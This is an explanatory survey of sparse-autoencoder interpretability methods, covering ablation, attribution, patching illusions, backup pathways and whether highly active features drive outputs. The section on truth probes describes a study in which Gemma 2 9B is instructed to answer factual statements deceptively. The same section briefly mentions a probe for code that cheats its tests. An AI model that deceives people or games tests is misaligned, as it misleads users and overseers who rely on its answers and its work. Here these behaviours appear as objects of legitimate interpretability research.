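| Zero ablation | $-z_j\,d_j$ | Removes it |
| Mean ablation | $(r_j - z_j)\,d_j$ | Holds it at its average activation, $r_j$ |
| Steering | $\varepsilon\,d_j$ | Pushes it up or down by a chosen amount, $\varepsilon$ |
| Patching | $(z_j^{A} - z_j)\,d_j$ | Gives it the activation $z_j^{A}$ that it has on another text, $A$ |

Ablating every feature takes one run of the model per feature, which is slow when an SAE has thousands of them. *Attribution* is a cheaper estimate. If $F(h)$ is the output, its gradient $\nabla F$ gives the rate at which the output changes as $h$ moves in each direction. For zero ablation, the estimated change is

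$$\Delta F \approx -z_j\,(d_j^\top \nabla F)$$

The estimated effect of ablating a feature is its activation times the gradient along its direction, with a minus sign because ablation removes the feature. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives this estimate for every feature at once.

Zero and mean ablation can give opposite results. An informal post titled *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a test of which attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in an attention block) was responsible for an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing that output with its average raised the activation by 7%. The sizes come from a single run, but the disagreement appeared with all three SAEs that the author trained. One likely reason is that zero is an unusual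 value for a head's output. Zero is a normal value for a sparse feature, which is off most of the time, but not for a dense feature, which fires on most tokens.

Researchers also have to choose which tokens to edit. Guo and colleagues compared attribution with a linear probe that read each feature only at the last token of the prompt. For 29% to 37% of the features they examined in GPT-2 and two Gemma models, attribution predicted a noticeable effect from ablation while the probe implied almost none. Almost none of these features fired on the last token, so an ablation restricted to that token would have missed them too.

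### A small example

Suppose a model's output depends on its activation vector through a weighted sum, and two features are active. Feature A has an activation of 10, but its direction is one that the output ignores, so its weight is 0. Feature B has an activation of 1, and its direction has a weight of 3. The output is

$$10 \times 0 + 1 \times 3 = 3$$

Ablating feature A leaves the output unchanged, while ablating feature B lowers it by 3. Ranking the features by activation would still put A first. Even if A fired only on favourable film reviews, had an accurate description and predicted the label perfectly, it would still have no effect on this output.

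Attribution gets this example exactly right, because the gradient along A's direction is 0 and the gradient along B's is 3. It can fail when the output isn't a simple sum. Suppose the output can't rise above 3 and B's activation is 2, so the sum is 6 but the model outputs 3. A small change to B's activation doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0 and attribution estimates B's effect as 0, although ablating B would lower the output from 3 to 0.

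Real models contain many such nonlinearities, but Guo and colleagues found that the approximation worked well for modest edits in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, attribution predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases. The linear probe did so in only 17% to 35%, partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. For small steering steps, attribution was almost exact. At a steering strength equal to the feature's highest observed activation, it still nearly always had the right sign. At five times that strength, the true effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half. Attribution is therefore useful for choosing which features to ablate, but it is a poor substitute for running the experiment when the edit is large.

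### Keeping the reconstruction error

The part of the activation vector that an SAE fails to rebuild can also affect the output. In the notation of Lamsiyah and colleagues, $z$ is the list of all feature activations, $D$ the decoder's matrix of feature directions, $b$ its offset and $e$ the reconstruction error, so that

$$h = b + Dz + e$$

To change the features from $z$ to $z'$ and leave everything else alone, we keep $e$:

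$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

If we instead replace $h$ with the SAE's output, $b + Dz'$, we edit the features and also delete everything the SAE failed to capture.

Suppose that in the small example the SAE's error, the part of $h$ it fails to rebuild, adds 2 to the output, so the intact model outputs 5. Ablating A while keeping the error leaves the output at 5, which is correct because A has no effect on it. Setting A to zero and replacing $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction gives 3. We might attribute this drop of 2 to A, but it came entirely from the missing error.

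A *null edit* exposes this mistake. We run the same procedure without changing any feature, so $z' = z$ and the output should stay the same. It does with the first formula, but with the replacement method it falls from 5 to 3. The damage in a real model can be large, as Gao and colleagues found when they replaced GPT-4's activations with an SAE's output.

### Controls

Removing an active feature may disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the feature's description. Researchers therefore repeat the test on similar features with different descriptions.

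*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports such a comparison on two layers in each of two small Pythia models. The researchers labelled each SAE feature with the next token that was most over-represented where the feature fired, and took the 150 most strongly associated features from each layer. They then ablated each feature and checked whether the model's predictions of that token got worse by significantly more than its other predictions. Of the 405 features they could test against controls, 45% passed. Only 0.5% of the controls passed the same test; these were features from the same layer that fired about as often and as strongly but had other labels. The labels therefore carried information about what the features do, but more than half of the features failed the test despite their strong association with the labelled token.

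The test can fail too, so the researchers checked it with directions that ought to pass. For each token, they ablated the direction in which its logit rises fastest, which should hurt predictions of that token more than others. In the two layers of the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions. But in one layer of the larger model, ablating them hurt predictions of the token *less* than other predictions 93% of the time. A feature that failed in that layer may have failed only because the test didn't work there. In the smaller model's two layers, where the test worked, 40% of the labelled features passed.

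A control should also match the size of the edit. Two sets of ten features can remove very different amounts from the activation vector, and because directions overlap, we can't get the size by adding up the activations. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) handles this by adding random features to a control set $R$ until its total contribution is about as long as that of the set under test, $S$:

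$$\Big|\,\|D z_R\|_2 - \|D z_S\|_2\,\Big| \le \tau\,\|D z_S\|_2$$

Here $z_R$ and $z_S$ are the activations with every feature outside the set zeroed, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. A larger edit doesn't always have a larger effect. In the example about the language of Turkey, the edit from ablating the top-ranked feature was four times as large as the edit from ablating the 23rd-ranked one, but it changed the answer much less.

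*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares the effect of ablating features associated with a single token in Gemma 2 2B with that of ablating five random control features of similar magnitude for each, at the same positions. Ablating the single-token features lowered the token's logit more than ablating the controls did, even in the quarter of cases with the weakest activations, so strong activation alone doesn't explain the effect. Ablating the controls had almost no effect, which makes this a weak test, because a random feature is seldom related to the token. Features that fire on the same texts for a different reason would be a harder test.

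A steering test should also check that the output stays coherent. If we steer hard enough with a feature for weddings, the model may just repeat the word "wedding", which would get a perfect score if we only counted wedding words. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for steering a model into a chosen language that avoids this problem by scoring both the language and the relevance of the response. They also recommend trying a range of strengths, measuring effects on unrelated tasks, and using replacement values that occur naturally. Even an edit that keeps the reconstruction error can put the model in a state that no text would produce.

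The texts used to choose and label a feature shouldn't also be used to test it. *Null Controls* trained its SAEs on 60% of its text, labelled the features on another 20% and ablated them on the last 20%, with different articles in each part. It had to set aside 191 of its 600 features because the labelled token was too rare in the last part, and 118 of these had the same label, the "send" in "Townsend". That token occurred 140 times in the labelling text, all in one article, and never in the test text.

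### Testing many features at once

When someone ablates hundreds of features, some will seem to matter by chance, just as with correlations. Khera addresses this in an ICML 2026 workshop poster with an ablation test that controls the false discovery rate.

In this standard interpretability task, the model reads an unfinished sentence such as "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul handed the menu to" and should continue with "Anna", the name that appears only once. Khera tested 89 candidate features from publicly available SAEs for GPT-2 small, with a target false discovery rate of 5%.

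Khera compared runs with and without each feature ablated, and combined the results into a measure of evidence called an *e-value*. A simplified version works like a bet. We start with 1 unit of money, and before each sentence we stake half of what we have on the ablation making the model's answer worse. If it does, our money grows by half, and if the answer improves, we lose half. If the feature has no systematic effect, both results are equally likely, and on average we end with what we started with. The chance that our money *ever* reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, however long we go on. We can therefore check the results after every sentence and stop whenever we like, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

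With many features, the required e-value has to be higher. The rule that Khera used, called e-BH, sorts the $K$ candidates by e-value and selects the top $k$, for the largest $k$ at which

$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

where $e_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value and $\alpha$ is the target rate. The guarantee holds however the features depend on one another, which is convenient because SAE features often overlap.

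Khera's test selected six of the 89 features. By the formula, each must have had an e-value of at least $89/(0.05 \times 6) \approx 297$, which would take fifteen wins in a row in the simplified bet. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. On an artificial task with known answers, the test made no false discoveries in ten runs, but it found features in proportion to the size of their effects. Some of the 83 unselected features may therefore have effects too small for the test to detect.

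Gaussian knockoffs, the method Enkhbayar used, selected none of the 89. The two methods test different hypotheses, so this result doesn't mean that the ablation test is simply more sensitive. Knockoffs test whether a feature's activation adds information about the label beyond what the other features provide, while Khera's ablation test checks whether the model does worse without the feature. Feature A in the small example could pass the knockoff test but would fail the ablation test. A feature that fires equally on every sentence in the task would fail the knockoff test, because an activation that never varies can't predict anything, but it would pass the ablation test if the model needed it.

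A yes-or-no result also doesn't show how large the effect is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) puts confidence intervals around the results of interventions. These intervals likewise remain valid if the researcher checks the results as they come in or steers the experiment towards suspected failures. In experiments that included GPT-2 small on the same name-completion task, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

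### Patching through a dormant pathway

Even a large and statistically secure effect can come from a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this happens when researchers patch along a direction.

Take two texts, $A$ and $B$, with activations $h_A$ and $h_B$. Patching from $A$ into $B$ along a direction $v$ of length one gives

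$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

For the patch to do anything, $v$ must differ between the two texts, and moving along $v$ must be able to change the output. We would like one direction in the model to have both properties. But we can also build $v$ from two unrelated directions that have one property each:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

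The activation's value along the disconnected direction differs between the two texts, but it doesn't affect the rest of the model. Its value along the dormant direction could affect the output, but is the same for both texts. Patching along either direction alone therefore leaves the output unchanged. Patching along their sum can change the output, because it shifts the activation along the dormant direction by half the difference between the texts along the disconnected one.

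Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The third value carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it is zero on every real input. Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch seems to have found where the network stores its input, but it leaves the third value unchanged and affects the output only through the dormant second value.

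They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. Earlier research had shown that certain attention heads record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two sets of heads and seemed to contribute little. The researchers used *distributed alignment search*, which looks for a direction that changes the output in a desired way when patched, on both that MLP's hidden activations and the residual stream after the same layer. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

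| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
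| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing the MLP's entire activation didn't shift the model toward the wrong name at all. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual stream direction is faithful to the model's computation. They expect such illusions to be common in MLPs, partly because an MLP has many more hidden values than outputs. In GPT-2 small, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of an MLP's hidden activations have no effect on what the MLP adds to the residual stream.

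Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and show that the test for it can wrongly flag a direction that everyone agrees is correct. In the tiny network, the third hidden value carries the signal. But the output also ignores the combination $(0, -1, 2)$, since $2 \times (-1) + 1 \times 2 = 0$, and this combination overlaps with the third value's direction. If we remove the ignored part of that direction and patch from 5 into 1 again, the output rises only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the test classifies the correct direction as an illusion too.

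Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, and they read this as a failure to find anything. A percentage reduction in preference can look impressive when almost nothing has changed, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components often contribute to the same signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only produce the one answer it was trained to produce.

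Wu and colleagues are right that an illusion can't be defined by what happens when the ignored part is removed, and the factual-recall experiment looks vulnerable to overfitting. But their counterexample doesn't explain why patching the whole MLP failed to reproduce the effect of patching one direction inside it. The MLP might contain two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't exclude this, but they think it is unlikely because they found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Since such directions exist even in an MLP that has learned nothing, finding one in the trained MLP is poor evidence of what that MLP does.

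An SAE feature is less exposed to this problem than a direction found by searching for patches that work, because SAE training doesn't use the model's output. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an SAE's encoder could still read along a mixed direction like the one in the tiny network, though they don't claim that trained SAEs generally do. Makelov and colleagues recommend working on the residual stream, because all information passing from earlier layers to later ones at the same token must go through it. By that reasoning, patching results are more suspect when the SAE was trained on an MLP's hidden activations.

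### Backup pathways

Ablation can also miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose the output is the larger of two features' activations, and both are 3. Ablating either one leaves the output at 3, because the other is still 3, so we might conclude that the model uses neither. If we ablate both, the output falls to 0.

Language models contain backups of this kind. Makelov and colleagues mention that GPT-2 has spare attention heads that act somewhat like its main name-copying heads. They also cite research from 2023 in which ablating one component activated later ones that are usually quiet. In such cases, the ablation triggers the activity that hides its effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn that a failed ablation may reflect redundancy and doesn't by itself prove that a feature is irrelevant.

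Ablating several features together can reveal a backup, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Another option is to add the feature where it is normally inactive. *Null Controls* tested the same 405 features this way, and 65% helped the model predict the labelled token. Of the 222 features that had failed the ablation test, 100 passed this one, and the other 122 (30% of all 405) passed neither. Some of the 100 may have backups, but the second test had no matched controls, and a feature can promote a token when added even if the model doesn't normally rely on it to do so.

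### Averages that hide opposite effects

Most of these results are averages over many texts, so effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a feature in GPT-2 favours whichever name comes first. In "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul handed the menu to", the right answer, Anna, comes first, so ablating the feature reduces Anna's lead over Paul, say by 2. In "After Paul and Anna sat down, Paul handed the menu to", Anna is still the right answer but comes second, so ablation increases her lead by 2. If the dataset has equal numbers of both sentences, the average effect is zero, although ablation changes the lead in every sentence.

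If 80% of the sentences are of the first kind, the same ablation reduces the lead by 1.2 on average. We might then report that the feature helps the model find the right name, even though it helps with one word order and hurts with the other. The average depends on the dataset's mix of sentences. Averages can also mislead in steering tests, where the average effect can rise smoothly with steering strength while the effect on a sizeable minority of texts goes in the opposite direction.

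Statistical guarantees don't remove this difficulty, because they apply to the average over whatever texts and interventions the researcher chose. Asiaee partly addresses the problem by stating that choice explicitly and showing how changing it affects the result. A simpler precaution is to report the spread of effects along with the average, and to give separate results for groups of texts where the effect might differ. Guo and colleagues, for instance, grouped their prompts by task, answer and length before averaging. Grouping works only for differences that someone has thought of, and a researcher who tries enough groupings will eventually find one that seems to matter by chance.

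## Do the most active features drive the model's output?

People often explain what a model does with a text by listing the features that fire most strongly on it and reading their descriptions. This is only useful if features that fire strongly also have a strong effect on the output. In the small example of features A and B, A had ten times B's activation but no effect on the output. To find out how often this happens in real models, researchers rank features by activity and by causal effect, then compare the two rankings.

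### Removing the most active features

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Beyond Input Activations*. They used SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which each answer is a few words from a passage of about 120 words. They kept only the questions that Gemma 2 9B answered correctly, removed some of the SAE's features at layer 9, and counted how many of the model's answers still exactly matched the correct answer.

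They chose which features to remove using two rankings, one by each feature's average activation over the prompt's tokens and the other by its average attribution for the model's answer over the same tokens.

| Features removed | Answers still right after removing the most active | Answers still right after removing those with the highest attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
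| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

In the last row, the number of features removed is half the number that fire on a typical token. Removing that many of the most active features changed nearly half of the model's answers, while removing the same number of the least active left 98.4% intact, so activity does carry information about which features matter. The activity ranking works worst at the very top. Removing the ten most active features, about as many as anyone would read through, left more than nine in ten answers intact.

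We should expect attribution to do better in this comparison, because it uses the gradient of the same answer to estimate the effect that the test measures. The small effect of removing the ten most active features is more informative, especially as removing them probably changed the activation vector more than removing the other ten did.

Shu and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's output, which left out the reconstruction error. This omission alone did not appear to cause wrong answers, because every answer stayed correct when they removed only the lowest-ranked feature. However, exact matching is a strict measure, and some of the answers it counted as wrong were partly right.

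The gap was wider in later layers. At layer 20, removing the more active half left 73.8% of answers correct, while removing the half with the highest attribution left 9.1% correct. At layer 31, the figures were 69.5% and 6.5%. The gap was narrower in Llama 3 8B, where 80.0% of answers were still correct after removing the ten most active features and 58.1% after removing the ten with the highest attribution. Most of the percentages for Llama are multiples of 1/35, which suggests a small sample.

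The group also removed the top features for one question and put in the top features from another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer the other question instead. It did so 8.0% of the time with ten features chosen by attribution and 4.6% of the time with ten chosen by activity. Using more features lowered the success rate. Even features that an answer depends on are seldom enough to produce that answer when the model is asked a different question.

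### Why strongly active features can be beside the point

Each SQuAD passage comes with several questions, so Shu and colleagues could change only the question and check how much the rankings changed. Of the roughly 51 most active features, 90% stayed the same, compared with only 50% of those with the highest attribution. Most of the strongly active features therefore seem to reflect the passage, which makes up most of the prompt. They may well help the model read the passage, but a feature that fires equally strongly for every question can't by itself explain why the model gives one answer rather than another.

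Templeton and colleagues had described a similar case a year earlier, in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured how much each active feature contributed to the model scoring "Sacramento", the right answer, above "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects represented plausible steps toward the answer: Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team.

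The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, and the California feature was 97th, so someone reading down the list of active features would have taken a long time to find them. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. Across the case studies, attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8.

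When the group instead asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features had the largest effects, and the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. So a feature's importance depends on the question as well as the text.

In a simpler prompt, a man called John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to predict how he feels. Several of the most active features fired on the marker that opens every text. Among the rest, the top feature by both activity and attribution represented a need to be alone. The second by attribution represented sadness, which is the answer, while the second and third by activity responded to the "be" in "want to be" and to the word "alone".

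Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". With some other prompts, or another wrong answer in place of "Albany", they found less revealing features through ablation and attribution, such as ones broadly related to trivia questions. The example shows that the two rankings can differ in a large model, but not how often they do.

Templeton and colleagues' remark in the same paper that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour doesn't contradict this, because they are comparing how strongly a given feature fires on different texts. A feature always pushes the model's state in the same direction, so firing twice as strongly will usually have a larger effect. But the stronger of two different features need not have the larger effect, as A and B showed.

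### Sensitivity without activity

If the activity ranking falls short because it ignores sensitivity, one alternative is to rank features by sensitivity alone. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, as part of a study of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Their probe is a single direction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They showed the model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False".

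The SAE's 16,384 features were ranked by how closely each feature's direction lines up with the probe's, and separately by the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The gradient had a correlation of only 0.07 with the features' average activation.

Unlike Shu and colleagues, Tiwari and colleagues didn't multiply the gradient by the activation. Their score measures how much the output would change per unit of a feature, so a feature that rarely fires can still score highly. The 0.07 therefore means that activity and sensitivity were almost unrelated in this setting. Causal effect depends on both, so activity could still be related to it.

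The probe's ranking and the gradient ranking shared about 12% of their top features. For example, they shared 12 of their top 100, where chance would give fewer than one. In the main experiment, ablating 16 of these shared features changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for 16 random features.

The group then compared more ways of choosing 16 features, repeating each ablation with five random seeds:

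| How they chose the 16 features | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's output, counting activation | 17.6% |
| High in both the probe and gradient rankings | 12.1% |
| Closest alignment with the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

A ranking that ignores how active features are can be as poor as one based only on activity. Ranking features by gradient alone did no better than ranking them by alignment with the probe, probably because many features with large gradients were barely active, so ablating them removed little. Taking activation into account made the probe's ranking almost three times as effective. Only 3 of the 16 features selected by this new ranking were also among the 16 best aligned with the probe.

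The size of the edits doesn't explain these differences. Ablating the 16 features closest to the probe removed more of the activation vector's length than ablating the shared features did (13.9% against 5.7%), but changed half as many answers. The shared features had a smaller advantage on statements that the group hadn't used for the rankings. On those, ablating the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and ablating the probe-only ones changed 8.5%.

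Ablating more features didn't always change more answers. The share of changed answers rose to 31% when the group ablated 96 shared features, then fell to 10% when they ablated all 126, because the last 30 pushed the answer the other way. The changes didn't make the model honest. In one run of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to affect how likely the model is to say "True", whether or not the statement is true.

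These results come from one layer of one model on one task. When the group tried the same analysis on a probe that detects code that cheats its tests, the SAE preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, and the rest was in the reconstruction error. Ablating the SAE's features had almost no effect on the probe, so the ranking couldn't have identified what the probe relied on, let alone what the model relied on.

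### Whether a feature is on at all

Ablating an inactive feature does nothing, since its activation is already zero. This can make a method look much better at finding important features than it is.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ran into this problem with SST-2, the film-review dataset that Enkhbayar used. They worked with GPT-2 Small and, unlike Enkhbayar, intervened on the model. They first trained probes to predict a review's sentiment from the SAE's features. They used SHAP to divide the credit for each prediction among the features, based on what each feature adds to different combinations of the others. They then ablated features and measured the change in GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

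They compared SHAP scores for the review in question with scores averaged over 2,000 reviews. With a linear probe, the single-review scores had an average correlation of 0.41 with the size of the ablation effects, and the averaged scores had a correlation of −0.27. This gap is weaker evidence for the single-review scores than it looks, because most features with high average scores are off in any particular review, and single-review scores take this into account.

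When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared only features that were on, the correlations became 0.20 and 0.29, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With a small neural network as the probe, the averaged scores did clearly better than the single-review scores, at 0.37 against 0.08. So the single-review scores' earlier correlation had come mostly from separating features that were on from features that were off.

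They were still better than the averaged scores at predicting which way an ablation would push the output, but their correlations were only 0.14 and 0.09 for the two probes. The gap looks large mainly because the averaged scores tended to predict the wrong direction.

The audit also found that methods for ranking features by importance can agree with one another and still be poor guides to what an intervention will do. On the neural-network probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed fairly well about which features were important, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But when the researchers steered GPT-2 with each of 116 features, the three methods' scores had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and were almost no help in predicting its direction.

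Xie and Al-Moubayed calculated attributions for a probe and then tested them on GPT-2, which has no reason to use the same features as the probe. The low correlations are therefore better evidence that the features a probe relies on often don't drive the model than that gradients can't predict the effects of interventions. When Templeton and colleagues calculated attributions for a model's own output, they found that the attributions matched ablation well.

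In a final test, the pair edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored 0.79 at picking out the features that had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it scored 0.52, although GPT-2's output still moved the expected way in 77% of cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The word's position could also be responsible, because they read the features only at the last token. An added word always came right before that token, while a deleted word could have been anywhere.

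### Features that fire often

Activity can also mean how *often* a feature fires, rather than how strongly it fires on one text. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared firing frequency with attribution across 20 SAEs of four types. They called a feature "causal" if its attribution score was high enough.

In three of the types, features that fired rarely were more likely to be causal, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. These types were standard SAEs with an L1 penalty; gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly; and "p-anneal" SAEs, whose penalty changes shape during training. In TopK SAEs, features that fired often were more likely to be causal, with a correlation of +0.74.

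Sarkar and Deka trace the exception to how TopK works. A feature fires on a token only if its activation is among the $K$ largest, so features that fire often also tend to fire more strongly, which raises their attribution scores. In the other types, features don't compete for a fixed number of places, so a feature can fire weakly on many tokens.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the result is weak. The paper is unclear about whether each correlation compares individual features or whole SAEs, and there were only about five SAEs of each type. The label "causal" also depends on attribution scores. In a check on Gemma 2 2B, these correlated well with the results of patching (0.84) but poorly with those of zero ablation (0.36) and mean ablation (0.19, which could be chance). At most, the study suggests that we can't assume a rule of thumb about firing frequency for one type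 of SAE holds for another.

The main experiment measured how the number of causal features changes as an SAE grows. Sarkar and Deka set their threshold so that exactly 2% of features counted as causal in an SAE with 16,384 features, so that percentage isn't a finding. They then applied the same threshold to an SAE 64 times as large. The number of features that fired grew 15.6-fold, but the number above the threshold grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. A larger SAE seems to add many features that fire without much effect. But with a threshold a tenth as high, the number of causal features grew 21-fold, faster than the number that fired, and the study failed the robustness check they had set in advance.

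They also had a language model rate how coherent 40 features were. The 20 with the highest attribution scores were rated 0.15 points less coherent than the 20 controls on a five-point scale. The sample is tiny, but it doesn't support the idea that the features easiest to describe matter most.

An audit of multiple-choice answering found a case where frequent features had by far the largest effects. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) searched two small Gemma 3 models for features that predict wrong answers on eight datasets. They ablated or steered with one feature at a time and measured the change in the *margin*, the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers.

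One set of features came from an adapted version of HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false statements by language models. These features fired on a median of 58% of prompts, against about 0.13% for randomly chosen active features. Editing one of them at the last token of the prompt changed the margin by 1.76 on average, compared with 0.24 for a random feature, but did not detectably correct more wrong answers.

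How often these features activate may not explain the large effects. HalluSAE favours features whose directions point towards particular answers, and the group scaled each edit to the feature's usual activation, so features that usually activate more strongly got larger edits.

The group also suspected that such features mostly track superficial properties. They scored every feature on how much it depended on the letter of the right answer, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, and the topic or text. A feature failed if it ranked in the top fifth on any of the four. Of the features that HalluSAE used, 95.5% failed every time, well above the roughly 59% of all features that would fail this strict test if the four scores were unrelated.

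Nourbakhsh and colleagues' own set contained 55 features that predicted errors, passed this screen and pointed towards or away from the right answer. They edited these features on the tokens of the question or the answer options. As controls, they edited random features that were active on the test data. Editing the selected features changed the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for the controls. When the model's original answer was wrong, editing a selected feature corrected it 0.189% of the time (about once in 530 attempts), compared with 0.058% for the controls.

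Both differences were statistically significant, but they had little practical importance. The selected features turned 35 wrong answers right and 36 right answers wrong. The 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations of a feature and a prompt, since the group tried five edits on each. After an adjustment for the size of the edit, the selected features kept their advantage in the margin only for the answer options. At the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, the random features had larger effects than the selected ones (0.237 against 0.154). Being active at that token was enough for a feature to have some influence, and predicting errors did not increase it.

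### Using activity as a guide

Activity is most useful for ruling features out. A feature that is off can't contribute to the output through its own activation, and in the experiments on SQuAD the weakest active features hardly mattered either. Ruling these out reduces an SAE's many thousands of features to a hundred or so per token. Activity is much less useful for choosing among the rest, because the strongest may represent parts of the text that have little to do with the answer. Attribution is better for deciding which of them to ablate.

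It is tempting to combine the percentages from these studies into one estimate of how many active features matter, but they measure different things.

| Study | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | 91.8% | Right answers that survive the removal of ten features together |
| Tiwari and colleagues | 13% | "True" or "False" answers that change, in either direction, when 16 features go |
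| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | 0.189% | Edits to a single feature that turn a wrong answer right |
| Sarkar and Deka | 2% | Features above a threshold that the researchers set to select 2% |

The first three numbers are shares of answers or edits, while the last is a share of features. We can't convert one kind of share into the other, because the effects of features may add up, cancel out or compensate for each other. For example, ablating 126 features changed fewer answers than ablating 96.

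Whether an edit changes the answer also depends on how large the right answer's lead was. An edit that lowers the lead by 1 will change the answer if the lead was 0.5 but not if it was 3. In the truth-probe experiment, ablating the same 16 features changed 24% of answers about Spanish translations and none about which class an animal belongs to. Tiwari and colleagues think the model was probably just more confident about the animals. A different mix of questions would have given a different overall percentage, even with the same features and model.

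To estimate the share of active features that matter to the output, someone would have to ablate each one separately on a broad sample of texts and measure the effect the same way each time. Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature, but only on a few prompts.

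## Why can a feature with a clear meaning have no effect?

A feature's label describes the text on which it fires, but its effect depends on how later layers use its direction. Backup pathways can hide a real effect, but some mismatches come from the SAE itself. An SAE can represent patterns that the model never uses, or capture a superficial cue but miss the behaviour that accompanies it. It can also split one concept among several features, or learn a feature that has the right direction but fires at the wrong times. The same feature can have more than one of these problems.

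### Patterns in the data that the model doesn't use

SAEs are trained to reconstruct a model's activations accurately, and those activations contain many patterns from the input text that the model never uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, argues that SAEs are therefore likely to find "features of the activations" rather than "features of the model", which are the variables the model uses in its computations.

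In the post's simplest example, a model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated, although every pair in the data lies on one complicated curve. An SAE can reconstruct the activations well by giving each short stretch of the curve its own feature. Each feature would have a precise description, such as "$x$ is near 2 and $y$ is near 5", but the model doesn't use the curve. Ablating one of these features would probably still change the output, because it would alter the information about $x$ and $y$ that reaches later layers, but the label wouldn't help us predict the change.

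A feature has no effect at all only if later layers ignore its direction. The post describes ten neurons that together approximate $x^2$. All ten vary with $x$, so an SAE has plenty to describe, but the output depends on only one weighted sum of them. The other nine dimensions have no effect. The activations don't show which direction matters, because that depends on the weights applied to them.

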